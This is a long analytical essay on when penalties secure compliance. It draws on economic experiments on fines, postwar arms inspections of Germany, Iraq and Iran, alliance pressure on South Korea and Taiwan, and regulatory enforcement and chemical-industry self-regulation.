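A second experiment varied the size of the fine. In *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), a working paper later published as *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), Tyran and Feld put 102 students at the University of St. Gallen into groups of three. Each student had 20 points to keep or put into a common pool, and every point in the pool gave each member half a point. A student who contributed all 20 therefore ended up 10 points worse off but gave the other two 10 points each. A "law" required full contributions, and anyone who gave less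 paid a fine. The mild fine was 4 points, less than the 10 a student could save by giving nothing, and the severe fine was 14.

When the experimenters imposed the rule, students contributed 30% of their points with no fine, 38% with the mild fine and 93% with the severe one. The difference between 30% and 38% could easily be chance. Other groups voted on the fines, and contributed 64% when they accepted the mild fine and 96% when they accepted the severe one. Choosing the rule made a large difference only when the penalty was too weak to work by itself.

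Tyran and Feld also asked the students what they expected the rest of their group to contribute. Students expected about a quarter of the full amount when neither of the other two members had voted for the mild fine, and about 95% when both had. Those who expected more from others also gave more themselves, even if they had opposed the rule. Once the group had accepted the rule, its opponents contributed about as much as its supporters. In the Brown experiment, however, the vote at first made a difference only to supporters. The results conflict on whether a vote wins over the losing side, and both studies had few people on that side.

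Average contributions were lower when students voted on the severe fine (about 76%) than when the experimenters imposed it (93%), because a quarter of the students ended up in groups that rejected the fine, and they contributed only 15%. With the mild fine, contributions were higher after a vote (about 47%) than without one (38%). An enforcer with a strong penalty may therefore lose more than it gains by asking for consent, while an enforcer with a weak penalty may have to rely mostly on consent.

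Pechenkina blamed the failure of mild pressure on the bad terms it leaves behind. The students had the same terms whether or not they had voted, so the experiment suggests a further weakness, that a mild penalty from outside gives people little reason to expect others to comply.

A small fine can even increase the behaviour it penalises. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than three dollars, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents then rose to about twice its earlier level.

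Once there was a fine, parents in the day-care study who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could think of the extra time as a service they had paid for. They also learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late. These are probably better explanations than resentment for why more parents came late. A company can reason the same way about a small fine, whether or not it is hostile to the regulator. The study is therefore good evidence against weak penalties but poor evidence that people dislike being forced.

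### Unfair demands and signs of distrust

The experiments that come closest to real backlash involve one person threatening or restricting another. In Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, an "investor" could send up to 10 units of money to an anonymous "trustee". The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee could return as much or as little as he liked. The investor also stated how much he wanted back, and in one version he could announce in advance that the trustee would lose 4 units for returning less. The two never met again, so the trustee gained nothing by being generous.

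Trustees returned 41% of the tripled money when no fine was available, 30% when the investor threatened one, and 48% when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. On average, investors who threatened a fine ended up with 9.2 units, less than the 10 they started with, while those who chose not to ended up with 13.8.

The threat reduced repayment much more when the demand was unfair. Returning two-thirds of the money left both players with the same amount. When investors asked for that or less, the threat lowered repayment from 43% to 35%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When they asked for more, which would have given them the larger share, it lowered repayment from 60% to 22%, and almost half of the trustees returned nothing.

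Investors chose whether to threaten, so the two groups may differ. Those who used the threat also sent less money, which could itself have annoyed the trustees. After allowing for how much investors sent and demanded, Fehr and Rockenbach still found that the threat reduced repayment by about 4.6 units. But making the fine available did not reduce repayment overall, because the harm from using the threat and the gain from holding back roughly cancelled out. Trustees returned an average of 8.2 units in the 45 pairs where the investor could use the fine, compared with 7.8 in the 24 pairs without it.

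In a second experiment with 50 pairs, investors first saw how trustees had responded with and without the threat. This didn't change their behaviour, and two-thirds still chose to threaten. Fehr and Rockenbach infer that investors wanted to punish cheats even when it cost them money. An enforcer may likewise apply pressure because it or its public is angry, not because it expects the pressure to work.

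Control can also cause resistance by showing distrust. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one student, the agent, 120 points. The agent could give any number of them to another student, the principal, and the experimenters doubled whatever he gave. The principal could require a small minimum or leave the choice to the agent. Agents gave about 12 points on average when required to give at least 5, and about 25 when left free. With a minimum of 20, the difference almost disappeared, because the requirement made up for most of the lost generosity.

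Each agent said in advance what he would do in either case, so the gap can't come from differences between the agents principals chose to control and those they didn't. When the experimenters set the minimum themselves, agents didn't hold back in the same way. This suggests that they objected to what the principal's decision implied about them rather than to the minimum itself. A rule that covers everyone in an industry may therefore cause less offence than the same rule aimed at one company.

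The size of this effect is in doubt. In *Hidden costs of control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the low and medium versions of the experiment four times, with 476 subjects in all. They mostly found that control reduced generosity, but usually not by enough to cancel out the principal's gain from setting a minimum, so control may still be worth using even though people dislike it.

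### When the penalty goes away

Resistance may also appear later, when the enforcer leaves. The day-care centres abolished their fine after twelve weeks, and for the remaining four weeks of the study parents kept arriving late about twice as often as they had before the fine. The small fine had turned lateness into something parents could pay for, and removing it didn't make them feel guilty again.

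Sanctions can also leave people trusting each other less once they are removed. In *Undermining trust and cooperation* (2006), the psychologist Laetitia Mulder and her co-authors ran three experiments in which some groups faced a sanction for not cooperating, and the experimenters then removed it. Afterwards, people in these groups trusted their fellow members less than people did in groups that had never had a sanction. While a penalty is in force, nobody can tell whether the others are cooperating because they want to or because they fear the penalty, and its existence suggests that they fear it.

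This would make an enforcer's departure more dangerous than the bargaining model implies. In that model, removing a penalty only restores the incentives the parties had before. If Mulder and her colleagues are right, the parties may be less willing to cooperate than if nobody had ever penalised them. This is one way Beardsley's theory could be correct, with a late rise in the hazard rate reflecting more than the delayed failure of fragile agreements.

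But in the experiments, a sanction damaged cooperation only when people had trusted each other at the start. Parties that need an enforcer, such as two armies that have just been shelling each other, usually have very little trust to lose. The finding is probably a better warning against introducing penalties where voluntary cooperation is already working.

### Penalties that people accept

In many other experiments, penalties work as intended. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gaechter (2003) let members of a group pay to punish one another even though they gained nothing by it. Cooperation flourished when members had this option and broke down otherwise. In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) combined 187 results from broadly similar experiments and found that punishment raised cooperation moderately on average. Penalties in the laboratory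 therefore typically help, and the cases in which they backfire need a special explanation.

Fehr and Rockenbach suggest that people judge whether a sanction is legitimate. Someone who punishes a free-rider at his own expense is defending the group, but an investor who threatens a fine is usually trying to get more money for himself. This explanation fits the effect of unfair demands in their experiment, although they didn't directly compare the two kinds of punishment.

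Official penalties can also replace informal ones without making matters worse. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) found that people privately punished offenders less when a law punished them, but mild laws were still beneficial overall because they produced more compliance at a lower enforcement cost. This conflicts with Tyran and Feld's conclusion that an imposed mild fine does nothing. The results probably differ because Tyran and Feld's students could not punish each other.

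The results are easier to compare if imposed penalties are contrasted both with no penalty and with a penalty that the parties chose or that the other player waived.

| Experiment | What it measures | No penalty | Imposed or threatened | Chosen or waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó and colleagues | Students cooperating | 15% | 50% | 72% (chosen) |
| Tyran and Feld, mild fine | Points contributed | 30% | 38% | 64% (chosen) |
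| Tyran and Feld, severe fine | Points contributed | 30% | 93% | 96% (chosen) |
| Fehr and Rockenbach | Money returned | 41% | 30% | 48% (waived) |

People behaved worse under a penalty than without one only in the last row. In that case, the penalty was small compared with what the investor wanted, the investor made the threat and stood to profit from it, the investor had passed up a chance to show trust, and the trustee had no say. Having no say doesn't seem to be enough to cause backlash, since the students at Brown had none when the computer imposed the fine and still cooperated much more than without it. A weak penalty isn't always enough either, as the mild fine at St. Gallen shows. Backlash seems most likely when several of these conditions occur together.

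### From students to companies and states

The students at Brown earned about $25 for just over half an hour, so showing displeasure cost them only a few dollars. A company that could lose billions, or a government that could lose a war, has much stronger reasons to set feelings aside and weigh the consequences. Backlash like that in the trust game should matter less when the stakes are high, unless the target was already nearly indifferent between complying and refusing.

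But companies and governments are made up of people, and some of them have reasons to resist that students do not. A prime minister who gives in to a foreign threat can lose an election even if giving in was best for the country. A manager may have less to fear, because shareholders tend to care more about profits than about whether a regulator has insulted the firm. If so, backlash should be a bigger problem for agreements between states than for the regulation of companies, but none of these experiments tested that.

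Laboratory penalties are also unusually reliable, because the experimenters saw every breach and collected every fine. If they had caught only one offender in four, Tyran and Feld's severe fine of 14 would have had an expected value of 3.5, less than the mild fine. Many penalties that look severe on paper may therefore be mild in practice, so the parties' consent may matter more to a real enforcer than the results for severe fines suggest.

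Companies and states can resist a rule in more ways than the students, who could do little except contribute less. Companies can lobby against it or challenge it in court, and states can look for allies or rearm in secret. Giving people a say in the rules that bind them is also riskier outside the laboratory. The students could only accept or reject a fine that the experimenters had designed, but a company that helps write a safety rule can ask for exemptions and smaller penalties. The rule it ends up supporting may be easier to comply with because it demands less.

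The effect of a vote on expectations is the finding most likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on pride or resentment. A frontier developer may delay a model for safety tests only if it believes its rivals will do the same, and their support for the rule could give it a reason to believe so. But the students voted anonymously, whereas a developer may endorse a rule for the sake of its reputation while planning to evade it. Its rivals would therefore learn more if it accepted a burden, such as admitting inspectors before the rule requires it.

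## Can a state be forced to keep limits on its weapons?

Powerful states have forced others to admit weapons inspectors several times in the past century. These cases are the closest precedent for an imposed safety regime because they combine limits on what a state may build, inspections, and punishment for violations. Unlike ceasefires, they usually limited one state and left its rivals free to arm. Germany's terms after the First World War were also a victor's settlement, and Iraq's in 1991 were close to one.

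### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men, abolished conscription and created an Inter-Allied control commission to monitor compliance, as German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses* explains. The treaty also banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. According to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, the commission chose where Germany had to hand over surplus weapons, supervised their destruction, and could demand any document it considered necessary.

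German officials cheated mainly by hiding and relabelling military equipment. They told inspectors that flamethrowers were for controlling insects and range finders for measuring the height of clouds, according to TribLive's *What Arms Inspections Wrought*. Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported that in June 1925 the commission accused Germany of obstruction, of secretly training young men and of concealing weapons. The army also trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, where the commission had no authority.

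The inspectors therefore knew much about the cheating, but their governments disagreed about what to do. UNIDIR's *From Versailles to Baghdad* lists conscription, the inspection system and general disarmament as the major points of dispute among the Allies. France wanted Germany to fulfil the treaty to the letter, with strict penalties for any deviation, according to *Interaction with the Allies*, a history of the occupation of the Rhineland. Britain was more lenient and wanted Germany to recover. The Allies' best leverage was the occupation. In January 1925 they refused to leave the zone around Cologne on schedule because of German violations, but they left a year later, after relations had improved.

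The commission withdrew on 31 January 1927. Its president, Marshal Foch, declared that Germany had fully complied. Time's *International Momentous Transition* called this untrue and said Foch knew so better than anyone, but still considered Germany disarmed enough to make France safe. The League of Nations took over supervision and never used its right to investigate.

The inspections had some effect despite the cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites British and French officials who believed the supervision had worked while it lasted. Hidden rifles and disguised training did not give Germany an army that could defeat France, but they did make it easier to rearm later. By 1924 the Allies estimated that Germany would need only a year to produce weapons at wartime levels.

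A year's warning is useful only if governments act on it. In March 1935 Hitler openly broke the Versailles limits by announcing conscription and an army more than five times the legal size. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build well beyond the treaty's limits. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, neither Britain nor France drove them out. A 1944 study described by TribLive concluded that only a complete and prolonged military occupation could have overcome German concealment. But better information would not have saved the arms limits in 1935, because the Allies already knew enough to act.

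### Iraq: what the inspectors found and destroyed

The UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire with Iraq in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi troops out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear weapons, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, use surveillance aircraft and set up long-term monitoring. An embargo on Iraqi oil was supposed to last until Iraq had disarmed.

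Iraq began by hiding much of what it had. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) calculates that it declared 48 operational missiles and hid 85, along with its entire stock of biological weapons. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had kept some banned weapons, but claimed to have secretly destroyed them the previous summer. For four years it denied having a biological weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Much of the rest became known in August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected after a family dispute.

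By March 1998 UNSCOM had nevertheless supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and the main biological weapons factory, Al-Hakam, according to its own list (UNSCOM 1998). The IAEA and UNSCOM also destroyed 16 buildings connected with nuclear weapons, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives.

The later disputes were mostly about access. Iraq began obstructing inspectors again in February 1996, and UNSCOM agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, the United States complained that this was a concession. Late that year UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq concealed things, which brought inspectors closer to the units that guarded Saddam. Some permanent members of the Security Council disliked this tougher approach, and the Council became less united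 in pressing Iraq. In October 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. The inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

A new body, UNMOVIC, resumed inspections in November 2002, but the United States invaded in March 2003. It then sent the Iraq Survey Group to search the country. The group found that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. It also concluded that Saddam planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so Iraq's compliance still depended on outside enforcement.

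### Why success in Iraq looked like failure

In January 2003, MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* argued that inspections had worked, if the aim was to keep Iraq's weapons capacity and potential for aggression acceptably low. Charles Duelfer, who knew how much the inspectors had destroyed because he had been UNSCOM's deputy head, argued in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq* that inspections could not succeed. Part of the disagreement was over whether inspections only had to keep the programme small or had to prove that it had ended, which would require accounting for everything that ever existed.

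Iraq had made that second task almost impossible by destroying weapons in secret. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, records that UNSCOM could not verify the destruction of seven Iraqi-built missiles. In 2003 UNMOVIC was still working through about 100 unresolved disarmament issues. A missing record could mean that Iraq had hidden a weapon or only that its paperwork was incomplete, and years of Iraqi lies made it plausible that weapons were hidden.

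Obstruction was also easy to misread, because its value as evidence depended on how likely an innocent Iraq was to obstruct too. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq has a secret programme, and expects a guilty Iraq to block a visit to a palace 80% of the time. If the official thinks an innocent Iraq would block it only 10% of the time, a blocked visit should raise the estimate of guilt to 89%. But if an innocent Iraq would block it 70% of the time to protect Saddam, the estimate should rise only to 53%.

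Saddam also had little reason to believe that cooperation would end the pressure. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. The following year Congress passed a law that made replacing the Iraqi government official American policy, according to another Washington Institute analysis. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that further revelations made an end to the sanctions less likely because they showed how much Iraq had lied, but that continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. She adds that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates, which made the problem worse.

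Coercion depends partly on assurance that compliance will end the punishment, and invented numbers can illustrate how much the lack of it might have mattered. Suppose the sanctions do Iraq 40 units of harm. If opening every site raises the chance of ending them from 10% to 30%, opening the sites is worth 8 units to Saddam. If it also makes a coup more likely, at an expected loss to him of 10 units, he will refuse. If opening the sites instead raised the chance to 80%, it would be worth 28 units, and he would accept the same risk of a coup. The sanctions are equally severe in both cases, but Saddam cooperates only when he believes that doing so is likely enough to end them.

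### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman build a general theory of arms control from the danger that inspections posed to Saddam. They ask why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree to limits and save the money. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival inspect everything, but the inspectors may also learn where to bomb, which units are weak or how the leader travels.

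In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can arm in secret and state A tries to detect it. A deal has to satisfy two requirements. The first is transparency: A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B would rather comply. Suppose B can invest k in a weapon that has a probability λ of succeeding in any period. If it succeeds, B is better off by G than if A had punished it. A detects a failed attempt with probability τ, and S is the most that A can offer B for complying. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, B complies if

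[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the reward that B risks losing multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either by detecting the work or because B's new weapon becomes known. If k is 2, λ is 20%, G is 70 and S is 20, the temptation is 12 and the left side is 4 + 16τ, so A needs at least a 50% chance of detecting the work. If satellites and spies give A only a 20% chance, there can be no deal unless B admits inspectors.

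The second requirement is that B stay secure, because beyond some level of openness A learns so much that it would do better to attack than to keep the deal. If B reaches that point only when the chance of detection passes 70%, any level of inspection that gives A a 50% to 70% chance will work. If B reaches it at 40%, no level will work, and the two states arm or fight even though both would prefer a deal.

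In this model, if inspections reveal only whether B is complying, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because B can allow enough inspection to make cheating certain to fail. A strong temptation to cheat therefore prevents arms control only when the necessary inspections are also dangerous.

| Arms | Could rivals check from outside? | Danger from inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
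| Large warships between the world wars | Yes, through spies and the press | None, because none were necessary | Treaties without inspections |
| Land and air forces in the same period | No, because civilian factories and recruits could quickly switch to military use | High, because they would expose weak defences | No agreement among the great powers |
| Long-range missiles, SALT I (1972) | Yes, once satellites had improved | None, because none were necessary | Treaty without inspections |
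| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 talks | No, because mobile launchers could escape satellites | High, with access to almost any site | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 talks | No | Low, with narrower access | Treaty with inspections |

The talks on intermediate-range missiles are the most useful case for anyone designing a regime, because the proposed inspections changed while the weapons stayed the same. The United States first proposed access to almost any missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such access to its own factories. In the second round it proposed inspecting a single production facility and using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided their generals had exaggerated the risk. The 1987 treaty eliminated the whole class of land-based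 missiles.

Coe and Vaynman draw on documents from the time, including British cabinet papers that record worries about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", so they are less likely to have called the danger severe only because the talks had failed. But a government that wants to cheat can also claim to fear spies. Their theory also leaves out domestic politics, which Vaynman takes up in a later book. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the book shows how uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

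Germany after Versailles fits the theory only partly. It accepted intrusive inspections because it had lost the war and couldn't refuse them. A state can therefore be forced to admit inspectors even when it thinks they are dangerous, but it can still obstruct them and hide things from them. The theory also doesn't explain why Britain and France failed to respond to open rearmament.

The explanation fits Iraq better. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq blocked visits mainly at Saddam's palaces and at the office that both concealed weapons and protected him. Captured recordings show him and his officials discussing whether an inspection request would endanger the regime. This concern explains the obstruction of the late 1990s well, but it explains less of the obstruction in the early 1990s, when Iraq was hiding real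 weapons.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off, the United States could have satisfied itself that Iraq was complying and there would have been no war. Their claim depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who think the main motive was fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it was a desire to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the invasion.

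### Allies who depended on American protection

The United States had much more success with two of its allies. South Korea began working towards nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after President Nixon had withdrawn a division of American troops. Its plan relied on buying a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials grew suspicious of such purchases after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. They threatened to withhold loans for a power reactor and warned South Korea that the whole security relationship was at risk. South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in early 1976.

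Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, after China's first nuclear test. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to give up extracting plutonium, and the United States later made it dismantle related equipment. Taiwan secretly resumed some of the work in the 1980s. In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. The United States then had Taiwan shut down the research reactor at the centre of the programme.

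South Korea and Taiwan both accepted IAEA inspections, but the United States also had intelligence sources, close contacts with officials and control over much of the nuclear fuel and technology they needed. The trade-off between openness and security was mild for both countries because the state that most wanted to see inside their nuclear programs was also their protector, so they did not have to fear that American officials would use what they learned to plan an attack.

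In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), which mainly examines West Germany, the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that a protector can stop an ally's nuclear programme by threatening to abandon the ally if the programme continues and promising protection if it stops. He calls this alliance coercion. The threat can backfire, because an ally that expects to be alone has more reason to want the bomb. It works when the ally depends so heavily on the protector that it can't risk the years without protection before a bomb would be ready.

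Suppose American protection is worth 50 to an ally and its own bomb would be worth 20. If the ally thinks there is a 60% chance that building the bomb will end the protection, it expects to lose 30 and gain 20, so it stops. But if it thinks the United States will leave anyway, it loses nothing by continuing. The threat to leave therefore works only if the ally also believes the promise to stay. President Carter's 1977 plan to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea weakened that promise, and he suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

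Dependence also helps explain why the results lasted. Zartman and Touval observed that a mediator's reward loses its influence once the other side has received it. An ally, however, receives protection every year, so the United States could repeat the threat for decades without ever carrying it out. Compliance was imperfect. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000. But neither country has built a bomb.

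Nicholas Miller makes a broader version of the argument in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He finds that since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear programme already under way. Their main success has been to deter countries that depend on the United States from starting one. The states that build weapons despite the threat are the ones with the least to lose, and because of this selection effect, the sanctions actually imposed mostly fail.

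The enforcer also has to want the limits more than it wants other things from its ally. During the Soviet war in Afghanistan, the United States kept giving Pakistan aid despite knowing about its nuclear programme, because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union. South Korea and Taiwan are therefore good evidence that dependence can make limits last, but not that a protector will always use its leverage.

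### Iran: a deal that its enforcer left

Iran has never depended on American protection, so the pressure on it has come from sanctions and the threat of attack. An opposition group revealed its undeclared enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France exposed another at Fordow in 2009. In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a bomb, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the other governments lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

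The IAEA monitored Iran's enrichment plants continuously and tracked its uranium from the mine onwards. It had to request access to other suspicious sites, and resolving a dispute could take up to 24 days. Coe and Vaynman think the rules differed because inspecting civilian plants revealed few other secrets, while access to military bases could have given the United States a list of targets. They argue that critics who demanded perfect transparency were asking for a deal that Iran couldn't safely accept, and that imperfect inspections may have been enough.

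The United States abandoned the nuclear deal first. President Trump left it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover missiles. About a year later Iran began exceeding the limits one at a time, mostly in the open, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%. It also reduced the inspectors' access. Iran had lost most of the reward despite complying, so it had much less reason to comply again.

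On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. Britain, France and Germany then used a clause in the 2015 arrangements that let any participant restore UN sanctions without facing a veto. Their right to do so was due to expire in October, which gave them a reason to act. The sanctions returned in late September, and the Europeans had then used up their strongest threat. Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, refused to recognise the sanctions and were unwilling to enforce them.

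The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes the memorandum as ending the war. But The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that it soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route, and that the United States is blockading Iranian ports.

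By late 2026 the IAEA could not locate 440.9 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The 60% material would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but have not been back to the bombed sites since June 2025. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

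Force has damaged Iran's nuclear programme but left inspectors less able to monitor it. Before June 2025 the IAEA was inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants. But his November report described regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran is thought to store its enriched uranium. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant in the same complex, which it was about to visit when Israel attacked in 2025.

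Iran's stated reasons for keeping inspectors out closely match the trade-off. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the IAEA's request was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. The United States has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector as one remedy, but this works only if the inspected state believes the inspector won't share the information. Grossi had to promise Iran in writing that his staff would try to protect confidential information.

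A government that was secretly preparing uranium for a bomb would give the same reasons. Iran may have both motives, as Iraq did in the early 1990s, so its refusal is weak evidence about what it is doing. The possible consequences are much more serious than in Iraq, though, because the IAEA had measured this uranium before it lost track of it.

Neither side is giving the other much reason to compromise. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that Iran told the IAEA inspections can't resume under the threat of American attack. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad. Trump said in November that the United States didn't need a deal, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said economic pain had made military action unnecessary. If that pain will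 continue whatever Iran does, it gives Iran no reason to let the inspectors in.

Grossi has proposed returning in small steps. A first step might borrow from the 1987 missile treaty and reveal as little as possible, perhaps only the amount and enrichment level of the uranium. But inspectors would have to go to the uranium to measure it, and that could reveal its location, which an attacker would most want to know.

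## When do regulators get unwilling companies to keep safety rules?

Unlike the governments that tried to disarm Iraq and Iran, a national regulator can close a company's plant without risking a war. Companies still break safety rules, partly because a regulator can visit only some sites each year and because the government may need the company too much to punish it severely.

### Persuasion with penalties in reserve

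Some regulators treat companies as partners and others as suspects. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed combining the two approaches. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, an inspector explains the rule and helps the company meet it. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, then a criminal penalty. At the top, it suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. Once the company starts to comply, the regulator goes back to persuasion.

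Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), used the term "Benign Big Gun" for a regulator that can rely on persuasion because it has severe penalties available. Such a regulator also needs a range of milder penalties, since no company would believe a threat to close it over a missing safety record. A company that ignores a modest fine then has reason to expect a harsher penalty.

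Persuasion also lets the regulator concentrate its penalties on the companies that hold out. Suppose 100 companies can each save 8 by breaking a rule, and the regulator has enough staff to fine ten of them 50 each. If all 100 break the rule, each has a 10% chance of being fined, so the expected penalty is only 5 and they keep breaking it. If only 20 break it, the same staff can fine half of them, so the expected penalty rises to 25 and these 20 would also do better to comply. If persuasion can bring the number of violators down to 62 or fewer, the expected penalty exceeds 8, and the threat of a fine can get the remaining violators to comply.

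It is therefore hard to judge a regulator by how often it prosecutes, since one that rarely does may be either feared or powerless. In *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, Braithwaite said that how often a regulator prosecutes seems to be a weak predictor of compliance. He thinks prosecutions matter when they make companies take the gentler stages seriously.

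*Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement, but it has limits. Gradual escalation takes time and repeated contact, so it suits rules that a company can break many times without disaster. If the first breach could kill thousands, the regulator has to inspect before it lets a plant open. An inspector who relies on persuasion may also become too friendly with the company. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups a role in enforcement, partly to prevent this. Braithwaite's favourite example is coal mining, where he credits union leadership and inspections by workers with helping to cut deaths more than a hundredfold over the twentieth century.

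The theory also fits threats to revoke a licence better than threats of military force. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* concedes that a severe final threat can backfire when it is violent. Its main evidence is that nonviolent resistance to governments has succeeded about twice as often as armed struggle.

### Chemical companies that policed themselves

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself by persuasion, with almost no threat of punishment, an approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member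 had to adopt. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but could choose by how much. They assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions data that American plants must report to the government, for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

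Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the Responsible Care programme. After joining, they improved no faster than other companies, and probably more slowly. After 1990 the yearly percentage reduction in emissions rose by about 11 points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that membership made careless companies look like careful ones. But they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. When they compared companies with their own earlier records, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members might also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

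Later research that better corrected for which companies joined found that the programme increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that the programme raised members' toxic pollution by 15.9%. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both findings could be right, because a company has more reason to follow a voluntary code on explosions, which destroy its own plant and injure its own workers, than one on pollution, which mostly harms other people.

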